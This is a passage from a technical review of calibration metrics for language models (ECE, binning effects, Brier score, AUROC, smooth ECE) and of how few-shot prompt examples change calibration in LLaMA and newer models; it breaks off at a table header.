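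Guo and colleagues use the version of log loss for whole distributions, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. Its expected value is lowest only when the model reproduces the true distribution over labels. This version needs a probability for every option, including those the model didn't choose.

### AUROC and other measures of separation

AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

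AUROC = P(confidence of a correct answer > confidence of a wrong one) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. In 48 × 14 = 672 of them the correct answer has the higher confidence, and in 940 the two are tied. AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924 = 0.59, only slightly better than chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so the badly calibrated model B in the first section could still score 1. Here, changing 0.95 to 0.80 leaves AUROC at 0.59, and changing it to 0.66 would too.

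ECE can miss a model's failure to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2024) shows two simulated reliability diagrams with the same ECE and overall accuracy. In one, accuracy rises with confidence but doesn't match it, so a simple correction could fix the confidence values. In the other, accuracy is the same at every confidence level, so correcting the values could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

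To detect this second pattern, Cheng and colleagues use a metric called MacroCE. It takes the average of 1 − p over the correct answers and the average of p over the wrong ones, and then averages those two numbers. Any constant confidence scores exactly 0.5. The score is sensitive to separation, but it is a poor guide to calibration, as the last row of this comparison shows:

| Metric | Original: 0.95 and 0.65 | Always 0.74 | Corrected: 0.80 and 0.65 |
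|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS error | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2005 | 0.1924 | 0.1870 |
| Log loss | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| MacroCE | 0.472 | 0.500 | 0.486 |

Correcting the overconfident answers makes MacroCE worse, because it moves the two confidence levels closer together. ECE and its variants can't distinguish the corrected model from the constant one. The Brier score and log loss rank all three sensibly, though the differences are small.

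### How the choice of bins changes the result

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Several recent studies of language models use 10, and the difference can change ECE a great deal. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.499 and are all correct, and the other half have 0.501 and are all wrong. With 10 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two halves, and ECE is 0.50. With 15 bins, all the answers fall into one bin from 0.467 to 0.533, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so ECE is zero.

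The true ECE of this model, without any binning, is also about 0.5, yet changing each confidence value by 0.001 would make the model perfectly calibrated. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that such cases exist however small the change. ECE can therefore change sharply when confidence values barely change, which also makes it hard to estimate from a limited sample.

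Errors can cancel inside a bin in less contrived cases too. Language models often give most of their answers a confidence above 0.9, so most answers fall into one equal-width bin. If half of those answers have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 92% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95.

Equal-mass bins, also called adaptive bins, contain equal numbers of answers, so they are narrow where confidence values are dense. Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. They work less well for stated percentages, because many answers can share the same value. If 4,000 of 10,000 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, ten equal-mass bins have to divide those answers arbitrarily between several bins.

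Coarse bins can hide calibration error. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma recalibrated an image classifier and measured the remaining error on 25,000 other images. With fifteen bins, the RMS error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. They also prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) therefore recommends adding the bin width to a binned ECE. With ten bins, this adds 0.1, which is more than the whole ECE in the worked example.

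### Smooth ECE

Smooth ECE avoids sharp bin boundaries. Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed it in 2023, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes in its overview of alternatives. Each answer has an error, y − p. The method spreads that error over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve K of width σ, adds up the curves for all answers, and measures the total area between the result and zero:

smooth ECE(σ) = ∫ | (1/N) × Σᵢ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) | dt

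The curve reflects at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. Its width, σ, is the value at which the result equals σ. In the worked example, the errors at 0.65 sum to zero and those at 0.95 leave a net error in one direction, so smooth ECE is 0.09, the same as the binned figure. For the model with values of 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE is only about 0.02 because that model is close to calibrated.

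The same kind of smoothing can replace the bars of a reliability diagram with a curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) plotted its results both ways and found the two diagrams mostly agreed. But smoothing doesn't address the constant-confidence problem. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth ECE plots made some recalibration methods hard to compare because the plots left out sharpness.

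### Small samples make good models look worse

Narrower bins hide fewer errors, but they contain fewer answers, so chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 20 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, all with a confidence of 0.7, the expected number of correct answers is 14, but 12 or 16 would not be surprising. ECE uses the absolute gap, so deviations in either direction increase it. The expected gap in this bin is 0.08, even though the true gap is zero.

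For a calibrated bin with n answers and accuracy a, the expected gap is approximately

0.8 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin will usually differ from the average confidence by chance. Quadrupling the number of answers in the bin halves the typical gap, which is about 0.008 with 2,000 answers. A test with 200 questions spread over ten bins can therefore give a perfectly calibrated model an expected calibration error (ECE) of several percentage points.

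Roelofs and colleagues measured this effect by simulation. They gave an artificial, perfectly calibrated model the same spread of confidence values as a real image classifier and drew a million samples of 200 predictions each. The binned calibration error was systematically well above zero. The upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, so comparisons on small tests tend to understate the difference between well and poorly calibrated models. The best number of bins increased with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive bounds on the bias that identify an optimal number of bins.

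One remedy is to subtract the part of each squared gap that chance would produce:

corrected squared gap = (acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc) / (n − 1)

In the worked example, this correction lowers the RMS error from 0.116 to 0.098. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) traces the method to weather forecasting, where researchers used it to correct the reliability term of the Brier score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the method can produce small negative values for well-calibrated models, and that a test based on the uncorrected error rejects such models too often.

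Roelofs and colleagues propose another remedy, which starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which the flat pattern described by Cheng and colleagues would violate. Roelofs and colleagues used different metrics to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The standard binned error led to the right choice in three cases, and their version did so in seven.

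### Intervals around a calibration error

A bootstrap interval shows how much a metric could vary with the choice of questions. The researcher draws N answers at random, with replacement, from the N in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the metric on this sample and repeats the process, usually 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) does this for ECE and the reliability curves.

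In the worked example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.19, so an ECE of 0.09 from 100 answers is very imprecise. The average ECE across the resamples is about 0.11, higher than the original 0.09, because resampling adds more random variation to the gaps. The interval does not remove the upward bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared error from statistical theory rather than resampling.

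It also helps to compare the ECE with the average that a perfectly calibrated model would score on a test of the same size, which is about 0.04 for 60 answers at 0.95 and 40 at 0.65. Single bins can be more informative. A calibrated model would make about three errors in 60 answers at 0.95, and would make twelve or more in fewer than one in ten thousand such tests. The overconfidence at 0.95 is therefore well established, even though the overall ECE is imprecise.

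Comparisons between two prompts on the same questions need a paired bootstrap, which draws the same questions for both prompts in each resample and records the difference in ECE. Pairing removes much of the variation that arises because some questions are hard under either prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses this test with 1,000 resamples.

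### Scoring the top answer or every option

So far, each question has had one confidence value, for the answer the model chose. A researcher who has probabilities for all the options can instead treat each option as a separate prediction, with outcome 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. Both versions are called ECE, and their values can differ by a factor of two or more.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. On every question, it assigns a probability of 0.90 to its top option and about 0.033 to each of the other three. Its top option is correct on 70 questions.

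| What is scored | Predictions | Confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top option | 100 | 0.900 | 0.70 | 0.200 |
| Other options | 300 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.067 |

Top-answer ECE is 0.20, while all-option ECE is 0.25 × 0.200 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.10. The Brier score also falls, from 0.25 to 0.13. The model is the same, but the 300 unlikely options have small gaps that bring down the average. With ten options and the same top confidence and accuracy, all-option ECE would be 0.04.

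Dhar and colleagues use the probability of the predicted label as the confidence, which gives the top-answer version. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense score all four options for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they measure P(True) or stated confidence, they ask about each option separately, so the four values need not add up to 1. The two papers' figures would not be comparable even if the models and tasks were the same.

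Scoring every option makes sense when the less likely ones matter. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns a 10% chance to an aggressive cancer. But someone who only wants to know whether to trust the model's answer needs a score for the top answer alone, and the score across all options can make severe overconfidence look mild.

All-option scoring also requires choosing whether to pool the options or score each label separately. If a model gives too much probability to option A and too little to option D, the two errors can cancel in a pooled bin. Nixon and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin on other data. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, this method cut ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error calculated separately for each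 category fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

The names of these variants are used inconsistently. Nixon and colleagues define "static calibration error" as an average of separate errors for each class, but *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used program pools the classes together and calls the result by the same name.

### Pooled data and separate subjects

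Errors can also cancel between subjects, as in the earlier example of a model that was underconfident on history and overconfident on arithmetic. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) showed this with real models in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. One model had an ECE of only 0.02 on a combination of five MMLU subjects, but each subject alone had a higher ECE, and the ECE for virology was three and a half times as high. They also tested LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, on all 57 subjects, and the pooled ECE was again lower than that of most single subjects.

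This pattern is partly a mathematical necessity, because combining subjects can cancel their gaps but can't enlarge them. With the same bins, pooled ECE therefore can't exceed the size-weighted average of the subjects' ECEs. Small samples add to the difference, since each subject has far fewer questions than all 57 together and chance inflates its ECE more. Li, Khandelwal and Guu acknowledge the sample-size problem for MMLU and report that the finding also held on XNLI, a multilingual test of textual inference with more examples per domain. This suggests that cancellation is real, though the raw gap between pooled and single-subject ECE exaggerates it.

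Correcting a model on pooled data can worsen its calibration on particular subjects. Li, Khandelwal and Guu tested Google's PaLM2-Large on many mixtures of MMLU subjects. Its average ECE on these mixtures was 0.063 without correction and 0.082 after a correction based on all subjects together. On XNLI, pooled correction reduced ECE from 0.059 to 0.049. Their own method trains a second model to predict a correction from about 20 unlabelled questions. The "few-shot" in their title refers to those questions, which don't appear in the prompt of the model that answers.

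How finely to divide the data is a matter of judgement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive error on the subset of questions it gets wrong. This error is not a fault in the model, because nobody can identify that subset before knowing the answers. Error within a subject, language or question type does count against the model, because users know these categories in advance and often ask questions from only one subject, language or type.

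### Consistency between answers

A model can have a low ECE on its chosen answers and still assign confidence values that violate the rules of probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou tested this with Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on 1,500 short factual questions. They drew 16 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer to each question can be right, so the total should be 1. The total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for P(True), so the model often expressed high confidence in several incompatible answers.

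They also compared the model's responses to two-step questions with its responses to the second step alone, where the prompt supplied the answer to the first. The second step alone should be at least as easy, but the model's sampled answers agreed less on it for 31% of the questions. With only 16 responses, chance may explain some of these reversals, but ECE could not detect the real ones because it does not compare related questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly objects that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC do not measure whether confidence stays the same when someone rephrases a question or an answer.

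### Entropy calibration for free text

A story or an encyclopedia paragraph has no single correct version, so there may be no outcome to compare with a confidence value. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a form of calibration that needs no correctness labels. Entropy is the average of −ln p over text that the model itself generates, where p is the probability it gave to that text. Log loss here is the same average over text written by people. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

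average of −ln p(model's text) = average of −ln p(human text)

A model's text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is higher than its log loss, and repetitive when its entropy is lower. Cao, Valiant and Liang tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On two collections of prose, larger models were hardly better calibrated than smaller ones. Instruction tuning lowered entropy but increased log loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Entropy calibration doesn't measure whether the statements in the text are true, so it can't replace the other metrics where answers can be checked.

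### Which metric answers which question

The right metric depends on the intended use of the confidence values. This table omits Pareto-front metrics, which describe trade-offs between training objectives, because they don't compare confidence with outcomes.

| Question | Metric | Worked example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | ECE | 0.09 | Direction, ranking, and errors that cancel within a bin |
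| Is the model overconfident or underconfident overall? | Signed calibration gap | +0.09 | Opposite errors at different confidence levels |
| How large is the worst gap? | Maximum calibration error | 0.15 | How many answers the gap affects |
| Are there large gaps that an average would play down? | RMS calibration error | 0.116 | Direction and ranking |
| Does the result depend on bin boundaries? | Smooth ECE, compared with binned ECE | 0.09 | Ranking and sharpness |
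| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier score | 0.2005 | Whether calibration, ranking or accuracy is responsible, unless split into its terms |
| How costly are mistakes made with near certainty? | Log loss | 0.643 | The same as the Brier score; it is infinite for a wrong answer at 1 |
| Do correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.59 | Whether the values can serve as probabilities |
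| Are the probabilities of unchosen options right too? | All-option ECE | Needs their probabilities | How overconfident the model is in its chosen answers |
| Does calibration hold for one subject or language? | ECE for that group | Needs group labels | Little in principle, but small groups inflate it |
| Does the model's uncertainty in free text match its loss on human text? | Entropy calibration error | Does not apply | Whether the text is true |

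## What measurements show as examples are added to the prompt

Adding examples to a prompt usually makes a model more accurate, but its calibration error may rise, fall or barely change. The first example often changes the error more than all the later ones combined, so a comparison of only zero-shot and five-shot prompts can look quite different from one that also includes one-shot prompts.

### LLaMA with zero to eight examples

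In 2023, Zhang and colleagues measured the calibration of Meta's LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, using prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples. For each test question, they sampled the examples from the task's training set. They took the probability of the model's chosen answer token as its confidence, computed ECE with ten bins, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

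Four of the eight tasks in their main results require only a label. In SST-2 the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in AGNews it sorts news articles into four topics. In RTE it decides whether a passage supports a statement, answering "True" or "False", and CB adds the option "Neither". The other four tasks are reasoning questions, for which the examples in the prompt explain each answer before giving it, and the model does the same.

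The results for the 30-billion-parameter model, with ECE first and accuracy in brackets, were:

| Task | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.083 (60.7%) | 0.163 (93.0%) | 0.139 (94.0%) | 0.112 (96.4%) | 0.080 (96.4%) |
| AGNews | 0.261 (37.0%) | 0.043 (83.0%) | 0.049 (81.7%) | 0.049 (82.1%) | 0.047 (85.5%) |
| RTE | 0.023 (67.2%) | 0.051 (74.2%) | 0.060 (74.7%) | 0.048 (74.8%) | 0.058 (75.2%) |
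| CB | 0.069 (50.0%) | 0.312 (69.6%) | 0.216 (78.9%) | 0.192 (81.4%) | 0.181 (79.6%) |
| Strategy QA | 0.204 (45.0%) | 0.154 (61.9%) | 0.174 (65.4%) | 0.161 (67.2%) | 0.152 (66.5%) |
| Commonsense QA | 0.048 (35.6%) | 0.232 (58.9%) | 0.290 (60.8%) | 0.283 (64.4%) | 0.289 (65.3%) |
| World Tree | 0.112 (53.4%) | 0.211 (57.0%) | 0.251 (62.1%) | 0.206 (64.6%) | none |
| OpenBook QA | 0.036 (38.6%) | 0.231 (56.1%) | 0.255 (60.4%) | 0.206 (64.8%) | 0.191 (66.2%) |

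The zero-shot figures did not vary between repetitions, because a zero-shot prompt has no examples to sample. They measure the model's performance with one particular wording, while the other columns average over many choices of examples.

### Does calibration get worse and then better?

Zhang and colleagues report that calibration first gets worse as examples are added and then improves. Results on SST-2 fit this pattern, with ECE nearly doubling after the first example and then falling steadily to about its zero-shot level at eight examples.

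The other tasks fit this pattern less well. On AGNews, a single example cuts ECE from 0.261 to 0.043, and further examples make little difference. Strategy QA also improves with the first example, though much less. RTE has a low ECE throughout, and from one example onwards its values differ by less than the variation between repetitions (a standard deviation of about 0.02). Calibration on CB and OpenBook QA gets much worse and only partly recovers. With eight examples, ECE is still 2.6 times the zero-shot value on CB and 5.3 times on OpenBook QA.

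Calibration on Commonsense QA does not recover. The figure for eight examples is unreliable because it has a standard deviation of 0.140 between repetitions and one of the paper's appendix tables omits it. But ECE was already 0.283 with four examples, with a standard deviation of only 0.045, so there was no sign of improvement by then.

The pattern also depends on the size of the model. On AGNews, the smallest LLaMA follows it, with an ECE of 0.067 zero-shot, 0.225 with two examples and 0.075 with eight. The 13-billion-parameter model's ECE varies between 0.045 and 0.121 without a clear trend, and the largest model's ECE falls as soon as examples are added. On Commonsense QA, the 13-billion-parameter model's ECE keeps rising, from 0.066 with no examples to 0.310 with four.

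A newer base model, LLaMA-2-7B, showed the same pattern on SST-2, with calibration error rising from 0.043 zero-shot to 0.223 with one example, then falling to 0.049 with eight. On AGNews, its error fell from 0.089 to 0.057 with one example, then rose to 0.123 with eight. However, a second table in the same paper gives the eight-example error as 0.053, with no explanation for the difference.

A similar discrepancy affects the row of the main results that best fits the summary. In the appendix, the ECE of LLaMA-30B on SST-2 is 0.106, 0.339, 0.310 and 0.287 for 0, 1, 4 and 8 examples, although the accuracies are the same as in the main results. The ECE values for two and three examples also match the main results, so the appendix row drops from 0.339 to 0.139 and then jumps back above 0.3. It looks like a mixture of two calculations. If the higher values are correct, calibration on SST-2 does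 not recover either, and the summary no longer holds for its clearest case among the largest model's results.

The CB figures are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that they seem to come from only 56 questions. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the test set, but almost all the zero-shot accuracies they report on CB are multiples of 1/56, such as 0.482, 0.554 and 0.571. If 56 answers from a perfectly calibrated model were spread evenly over five bins and 70% of them were correct, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.11. Repeating the experiment ten times with different examples does not remove this bias, because the questions stay the same.

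Accuracy on CB also varied widely with the choice of examples. With one example, mean accuracy was 0.696, with a standard deviation of 0.304 between repetitions. The jump in ECE from 0.069 to 0.312 is probably too large to be noise, but the slow decline afterwards may be.

### Underconfidence and overconfidence

ECE does not show the direction of an error, but accuracy sometimes limits what the direction can be. Split ECE into two parts, one from the bins where confidence is too high and one from the bins where it is too low:

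ECE = overconfident part + underconfident part

Only wrong answers can make average confidence in a bin exceed its accuracy, and no answer can have a confidence above 1. Each wrong answer among N therefore adds at most 1/N to the overconfident part, which gives

overconfident part ≤ 1 − accuracy

On SST-2 with one example, LLaMA-30B had an accuracy of 0.930 and an ECE of 0.163. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of that ECE, so underconfidence must account for at least 0.093. Average confidence minus accuracy equals the overconfident part minus the underconfident part, so average confidence was at least 0.023 below accuracy. The model was therefore underconfident on balance, even if it was overconfident in some bins.

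The same calculation works for every few-shot prompt in this row:

| Examples | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfident part, at most | Underconfident part, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.044 |

The conclusion holds whichever version of the SST-2 figures is right. The higher values in the appendix would mean even more underconfidence, at least 0.269 with one example. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the limit is not quite enough to establish the overall direction.

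Zhang and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for prompts with four examples and found that the models were instead overconfident on all four reasoning tasks. On Commonsense QA, the two larger models gave nearly all their answers with a confidence above 0.8, but the largest was right only 64% of the time. If overconfidence accounted for its entire ECE of 0.283, its average confidence was about 0.93.

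A rise in ECE after the first example could therefore mean that people check correct film-review labels needlessly or that they miss mistakes on reasoning questions. "Miscalibration" is too vague to describe the first example's effect because it covers both cases.

Larger models and longer prompts also produced more wrong answers with high confidence. On a Commonsense QA question about what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do, the 7-billion-parameter model chose "go somewhere" with a confidence of 0.50. The 30-billion-parameter model chose the same answer with a confidence of 0.97, after explaining that the person could go somewhere to see things. The 13-billion-parameter model chose "hear news" with a confidence of 0.87. All three answers counted as wrong because the answer key has "analyse". However, "hear news" seems reasonable, so some of the measured overconfidence may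 come from a questionable key.

On the reasoning tasks, a zero-shot prompt contains no explanation for the model to imitate, so the first example adds both a solved question and the practice of writing out reasoning before the answer. Zhang and colleagues link the worse calibration on these tasks to the long explanations. The rise from 0.048 to 0.232 on Commonsense QA therefore does not isolate the effect of adding one example.

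### Low zero-shot error at low accuracy

Several of the lowest ECE values in these experiments came from models that could hardly do the task. On SST-2, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had a zero-shot ECE of 0.051 and an accuracy of 0.483, slightly below chance. With one example in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 0.918 and its ECE to 0.134.

A model that guesses between two labels with a confidence of about 0.5 is well calibrated but uninformative, like a forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain.

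The Brier score shows what ECE leaves out here. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of the model's SST-2 answers had the same confidence. The Brier score is then the squared calibration gap plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy):

- **No examples:** 0.051² + 0.483 × 0.517 = 0.252
- **One example:** 0.134² + 0.918 × 0.082 = 0.093

By this estimate, the prompt with the higher ECE gives far better probabilities. Its calibration error can also be corrected, because the model is underconfident in answers that are mostly right. The zero-shot model's answers are useless, even though it has little calibration error to correct.

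This also affects how to read a curve that starts at zero examples. If ECE starts low because the model is guessing, the first example will probably raise it, since the model's confidence increases and can then differ from its accuracy. This is different from a competent, well-calibrated model losing its calibration. RTE is closer to the second case, with a zero-shot accuracy of 0.672 and an ECE of 0.023, and the first example raised its ECE by only 0.028.

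High zero-shot error can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that the average confidence of LLaMA-30B on AGNews rose from 0.214 with no examples to 0.821 with one. AGNews has four labels, so if the probabilities had been renormalized over the labels, the highest could not be below 0.25. These averages must therefore be raw probabilities, which are low whenever the model assigns most of its probability to text other than the labels.

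It is unclear whether the ECE figures use the same raw values. On CB, the reported zero-shot confidence averages 0.193 and accuracy is 0.500, a difference of 0.307. ECE cannot be smaller than that difference, but the reported ECE is 0.069, so at least on CB the two sets of figures must describe different confidence values. If the AGNews ECE figures do use raw probabilities, much of the drop from 0.261 to 0.043 could simply mean that one example got the model to reply with the label words.

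### An earlier finding of steady improvement

Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which they cite as showing that ECE falls steadily as the number of examples grows. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the earlier paper compares only zero examples with five. Calibration was typically good without examples and better with five, but two points can't show that error falls steadily. The comparison also leaves out prompts with one to three examples, where LLaMA's error was often highest.

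The missing points explain only part of the disagreement. Even with four examples, LLaMA-30B's ECE was lower than its zero-shot ECE on only two of the eight tasks, AGNews and Strategy QA.

Question format is another likely reason. In the BIG-Bench tests, the model chose from an explicit list of options, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that formatting was important for good calibration. It compared lettered options with BIG-Bench's default format and also tried replacing one option with "none of the above". A list of lettered options shows the model the possible answers even without examples. The SST-2 prompt used with LLaMA just ends in "Sentiment:", so without examples the model has to guess which words count as labels.

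The RTE results are consistent with this explanation. RTE questions end with "True or False?", and ECE was already low with no examples. CB questions also list the options, but ECE on CB got much worse with one example. CB has few questions, so that result is hard to interpret.

The two papers also tested different models. In the BIG-Bench tests, calibration improved with size and capability in almost all cases. The LLaMA models showed no such pattern. On OpenBook QA with four examples, ECE rose with size, from 0.130 to 0.191 to 0.206. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak zero-shot performance in models below 30 billion parameters may be a factor. That would fit the SST-2 figures, in which two models start at chance accuracy and therefore have a low ECE.

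The two results are compatible, because a capable model that chooses from listed options may well become better calibrated with five examples, while a weaker model that has to discover the labels or write out its reasoning may become worse. The LLaMA result still shows that more examples don't always help.

### Open-ended questions with six examples

Open-ended questions have no set of labels for a model to learn from the examples. Xia and colleagues compared a zero-shot prompt with one containing six solved questions, and used the probability of the whole answer as confidence. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of two data sets, TriviaQA and NQ. Unlike the original LLaMA, these models had been post-trained.

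On NQ, the harder set, all five large models had a lower ECE with examples. On TriviaQA, five of seven small models improved and two got worse:

| Models and data | Zero-shot ECE | Six-shot ECE | Models with lower ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five large models, NQ | 0.308 to 0.483, average 0.422 | 0.172 to 0.369, average 0.266 | 5 of 5 |
| Seven small models, TriviaQA | 0.167 to 0.336, average 0.267 | 0.085 to 0.419, average 0.197 | 5 of 7 |

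One of the two failures was small, from 0.195 to 0.209, and could be chance. The other was large, from 0.296 to 0.419.

Calibration mostly improved, but the models' confidence mostly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues measure this separation with the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered when the model skips those with the lowest confidence. This area fell for 11 of the 12 models. For Llama-3.1-70B on NQ, it fell from 0.722 to 0.640, even though ECE improved from 0.308 to 0.172. Few-shot prompts generally raised accuracy, which would normally increase the area, so the fall suggests that confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers less well.

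Zero-shot confidence scores could be better for choosing which uncertain answers to send to a person, despite their higher ECE. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, improved with examples on NQ, where its average over the five models fell from 0.404 to 0.320.

The prompts differ in more than the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt includes an instruction to give only the best guess, as short as possible, while the six-shot prompt has no instruction and presents the examples as earlier turns of a conversation. Xia and colleagues suspect that the few-shot prompts led to longer answers. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every added token, so longer answers would lower confidence and reduce overconfidence without any improvement in the model's knowledge. This length effect might also explain why separation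 got worse, since differences in confidence would partly reflect differences in length. A fair test would keep the instruction in both prompts.

Their paper also concludes that few-shot prompts are the best prompt style for calibration. That conclusion rests largely on separate models they trained to predict whether an answer is correct, so it is not a finding about the language models' own probabilities.

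### Newer models

In October 2026, Dhar and colleagues published calibration errors for more recent models as the baseline for a correction method. Their eight classification tasks include choosing a tool, detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions. The prompt states the task and the possible labels, then gives solved examples chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question. On most tasks, they ran the open models on 300 questions with each of ten random seeds. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 questions with each of five seeds, with 5, 6 or 8 examples in the prompt.

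These are the average errors before any correction, measured with smooth ECE and given in percent. Gemini's averages cover only four of the tasks, so the last column averages the random-example results for the other models over those same four:

| Model | Random examples | Similar examples | Random examples, four shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 18.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
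| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 |

Recent models are not always well calibrated. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-4-E4B have errors as large as many that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA, although the tasks and metrics differ. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, had a lower error than Gemini on all four shared tasks, including Commonsense QA (6.6% versus 11.9%). The two models may have been given different numbers of examples, so the exact size of the difference matters less than its consistent direction across tasks.

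Dhar and colleagues found that adding examples mildly reduced Phi-4-mini's average calibration error, while accuracy typically rose. Results on individual tasks were erratic. On When2Call, which tests whether a model calls tools at the right times, calibration error increased although accuracy was stable. On a toxicity task, calibration error fluctuated at the highest numbers of examples.

Their experiments on the design of the correction method roughly indicate the size of the effect. Averaged over the three open models, uncorrected error was 19.0% for prompts with 3 to 10 examples and 18.1% for prompts with 5 to 15. The ranges overlap, so the difference is smaller than it would be between, say, 3 and 15 examples. Still, a fall of less than one percentage point is small compared with the differences between models.

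The choice of examples mattered more. For Phi-4-mini, using similar examples instead of random ones cut the average error by 7.4 points, and most of the largest gains came on tasks where accuracy also jumped:

| Task, Phi-4-mini | Accuracy: random / similar | Error: random / similar |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 15 classes | 26.4 / 55.2 | 46.5 / 24.9 |
| MetaTool, 47 classes | 61.8 / 84.4 | 23.0 / 9.4 |
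| Massive Intent, 60 classes | 58.5 / 83.0 | 21.2 / 10.7 |
| Commonsense QA, 5 classes | 69.7 / 70.6 | 21.8 / 18.3 |
| Amazon Counterfactual, 2 classes | 78.0 / 76.6 | 15.3 / 17.1 |

When a task has dozens of possible labels, a few random examples often miss the right one, and similar examples are more likely to include it. On the two-class task, similar examples made both accuracy and calibration slightly worse. Much of the average improvement therefore seems to come from the model getting more answers right rather than from more cautious confidence values. A study that reports only "few-shot" omits how it picked the examples, a choice that can halve the error on some tasks.

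The example counts that Dhar and colleagues give for their averages start at three, and they report no zero-shot average, so their results don't extend the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts to the newer models. They also don't show the effect of the first example, which caused the largest changes in LLaMA.

Evidence on frontier models is even more limited. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only closed model in this comparison, and the version tested was a preview from September 2025. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine newer models and found no calibration figures.

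## Why examples in the prompt change confidence, and what attempts at correction reveal

Examples in the prompt can change a model's confidence in two ways. They show the model which words count as answers, so probability moves from other tokens to the labels. They can also make the model favour particular labels regardless of the question. These effects produce different errors, and a correction that removes one kind may leave the other in place. Whether a correction works is therefore evidence about which errors a model makes.

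### Learning which words are answers

Zhang and colleagues recorded the entropy of LLaMA-30B's next-token distribution at the point where the answer goes. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, and an even choice among n tokens has an entropy of ln n. A model that put all its probability on the four AGNews labels could therefore not exceed ln 4, or 1.39. The table gives average entropy first and average confidence second, and it includes DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories:

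| Task | Maximum entropy over labels | 0 examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
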